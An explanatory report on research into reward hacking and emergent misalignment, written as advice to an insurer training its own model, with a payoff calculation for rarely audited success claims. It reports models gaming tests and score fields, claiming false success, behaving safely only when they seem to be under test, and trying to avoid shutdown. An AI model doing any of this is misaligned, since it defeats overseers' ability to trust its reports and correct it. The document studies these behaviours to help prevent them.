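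Permitting the shortcut could work because a model that takes it is then following instructions, so training can make the shortcut more likely without strengthening the traits that go with cheating. Without permission, training rewards the model for acting against the evident wishes of whoever set the task.

Jose and Stastny got a similar result on Llama. They trained models with prompts saying, for example, that the only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. However, Jose and Stastny also cite an earlier outside replication, on other models, that found no measurable benefit.

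They then tried giving the permission in advance, to protect a model during later training by someone else. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model generated favourable statements about hacking and arguments for that view in debate. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. A company therefore can't rely on a model's statements about a shortcut to predict how training on that shortcut will change the model.

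A prompt that permits the unwanted behaviour during training also has to suit the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts tended to work better if they more readily produced that behaviour before training. The correlation was 0.57 in a reward-hacking experiment with the model Mixtral, so a developer can use this test to shortlist prompts but not to choose one with confidence.

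The suppressed behaviour can return under some prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method on models trained to write insecure code. Those models still showed broad misalignment when later given the prompt "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that marks the training environment with an invented word. Its model's misalignment score was 0.21 under the default prompt and 0.51 under a prompt that mentioned quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor, so it is hard to list the risky prompts in advance.

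For the insurer, permission would be a secondary safeguard at best. A model told in training that any clause number will do might not become dishonest elsewhere, but it would still learn to write letters that cite the wrong clauses. Permission can also make a model learn the exploit sooner.

### Harmless tasks and flawed environments

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning to cheat on minor tasks is enough to change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers collected over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a scoring method on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They removed examples with harmful content, then trained GPT-4.1 and three smaller models to imitate the rest.

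The trained models exploited scoring methods in new settings and preferred graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1 also gave answers unrelated to scoring, such as fantasies about ruling as a dictator, and tried to avoid being shut down. But these models learned from written demonstrations, so every example showed a completed cheat. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to find the exploit first, and it usually receives many rewards for honest work before it does. The researchers called the evidence preliminary and asked for tests with more realistic tasks.

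A team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM Research used reinforcement learning and built the flaw into the training environment. The models included base models, models trained to follow instructions and models that reason before answering. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the study, which the team presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

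| Environment | Flaw | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Writing style differed between test prompts and ordinary ones | To behave safely only when the style suggested a test |
| Answers with a self-awarded grade | Audits were rare | To claim success whatever the truth |
| Summaries | The reward counted shared words | To match words at the expense of usefulness |
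| Code sent with a score field | The model could change the field | To alter the score |

A company that lets a model report its own success could easily recreate the second flaw. Suppose, in an invented example, that a claim of success earns 1, an admission of failure earns 0, and a false claim that an auditor catches earns −4. If auditors check a share $a$ of the claims, a false claim earns $(1-a) - 4a$ on average. A false claim therefore earns more than an admission of failure unless auditors check at least a fifth of the claims.

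IBM Research reports that models that had learned one exploit tended to do better at others and to discover them faster. Training a second model on the output of a cheating one also made the second model cheat more. This matters to a company that uses its current model's best letters as examples for the next model. IBM Research gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear. Its results concern cheating that spreads to other cheating, a narrower claim than Anthropic's.

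### Signs that appear before the hacking

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, June 2026) examines what a model learns before its reward hacking becomes visible. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, on 3,200 programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A complete set measured true success but was not used in training. The model saw only the problems, with no hints about the weaknesses.

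By the end of training, the model's code passed the incomplete tests 86 per cent of the time. Its true success rate peaked at 49 per cent near step 100, then fell to 12 per cent.

At each saved stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs and asked three questions about each: whether it solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and, if it would pass without solving the problem, how. Two other language models scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how clear and specific it was. The combined score was the share of known hacks for which all three replies scored at least 4.

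| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Clear judgements of whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Clear predictions of whether the test would accept it | 47 |
| Specific explanations of how it could pass anyway | 103 |
| Combined score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking (at least 25% of attempts) | 164 |

The combined score thus gave about 40 steps of warning. It also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Saved models with a high score that were hacking in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts averaged 37 per cent after another 20 steps. Models with a low score that were already hacking in 15 to 30 per cent of attempts averaged only 25 per cent after the same interval.

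When the researchers repaired the reward by switching a hacking model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the faulty reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A company that discovers a fault halfway through a run may do better to return to a copy of the model saved before the problem began than to continue with a corrected grader.

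The score has limits as an alarm because it measures whether a model can explain a weakness, as a good code reviewer would. A strong model might score highly before any training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest score in the comparison of model families, 0.82, but hacked less often than the other instruction-trained models. A clear judgement also scores well on the first question, whether or not it is right. In its reasoning at step 40, the model called 82 per cent of the known hacks correct solutions. The rise over time is therefore more informative than any single value, and a threshold of 0.35 would need retesting for another model.

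Beigi and colleagues also tested every saved model on the questions Betley and colleagues had used to test for emergent misalignment, which involve no coding. Across saved models, the combined score accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in misaligned answers. Both rise during training, so this could be a coincidence of timing. The researchers reply that the score began to rise about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. That helps with prediction but does not establish causation, and the researchers describe this part of their evidence as a correlation.

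### Planted knowledge, chosen flaws and small models

Researchers had told the Anthropic model about the exploits. Synthetic documents that supply such information could also teach a model to associate hacking with bad character. Jose and Stastny found that their favourable documents raised misalignment on one test before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic responds that misalignment also spread when the information came only from the prompt. Beigi and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their models found the weaknesses unaided and still gave misaligned answers more often.

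The choice of environments raises a more serious objection. Anthropic selected tasks that it knew to be exploitable, IBM built its flaws on purpose, and in the Llama replication a correct program would fail the altered tests. These designs show what happens after a model learns to hack, but not how often an ordinary reward would teach it to. Anthropic's tasks did come from its real training, which makes their flaws more realistic. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their three known weaknesses may not represent the variety found in practice.

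Tests on small models could understate or overstate the risk in larger ones. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in only 8 per cent of attempts at the end of training, compared with 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. A test on a very small model might miss the problem. The Llama replication shows that the effect can also appear at 70 billion parameters, but it covers only one model and one environment.

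In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to reward-hack. Both scored 0 per cent on the main test for misalignment but showed some misaligned behaviour on other tests. In GPT-4o, a feature they associate with a toxic persona had become more active. Experiments on other open-weight models have also given mixed results, and some models habitually reward-hacked but didn't otherwise change their behaviour. The evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to sabotage or blackmail.

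### A short run on an open-weight model

The Llama replication comes closest to what a company might do. It used a downloadable model, about a hundred problems and 24 updates, so a short training run isn't necessarily safe. But its prompt described the exploits and its tests rewarded incorrect programs, and few companies would do either on purpose.

None of these studies trained a model on a company's own rubric, reward model or customer records and then looked for misconduct on unrelated tasks. No direct evidence was found on whether rewarding a model for padding letters, flattering customers or citing any clause leads to sabotage or deception elsewhere. The proposed mechanism suggests that the answer depends on whether the model represents the behaviour as cheating. Padding a letter hardly counts as cheating, but inventing a clause number comes closer, especially if the prompt says to cite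 only clauses that the model has checked. The insurer should therefore check whether its reward model rewards responses that break instructions in the training prompts.

Puri and Prakash (2026) provide more direct evidence about reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They trained two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers in which the harmful answer counted as better. Before this training, neither version preferred the harmful answer in any of their tests. Afterwards, the version built on Llama preferred it in 86 to 97 per cent of pairs from seven other subjects, such as law and home safety. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, so a company checking that score alone might have approved it.

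The control run is more relevant to the insurer, because nobody there would label harmful advice as better. In that run, Puri and Prakash used 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers and marked the more polite answer in each pair as better. The resulting reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5 per cent of test pairs, up from zero, and in 22 per cent of the medical ones. The average score gap between sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3. A company that trains a reward model on tone should check that it still penalises bad advice.

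### Tests outside the trained task

The blind reviews and reserved claims described earlier cover only the letters. To find wider changes, the insurer has to run a second set of tests on the model before training it, then repeat them with the same settings afterwards. Some downloaded models already misbehave, and without the first run the insurer might blame its reward for those faults. It might also miss a decline in a model that started out well.

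The tests should match the ways staff can use the model. After ordinary safety training, Anthropic's model behaved well in chat but badly with tools, so a questionnaire about honesty would not have revealed the problem. If the insurer's model can open claim files, testers could give it a task it can't complete and check whether it admits this. They could also leave a colleague's confidential record where the model can open it, or ask it to review a program that monitors the model's own letters. Some prompts should resemble those used in training, particularly if the insurer permitted a shortcut.

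As with the letters, a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. The insurer can't run hundreds of attempts in every situation, so it should run the most where a single failure would do serious harm, and withhold tools the model doesn't need for writing letters.
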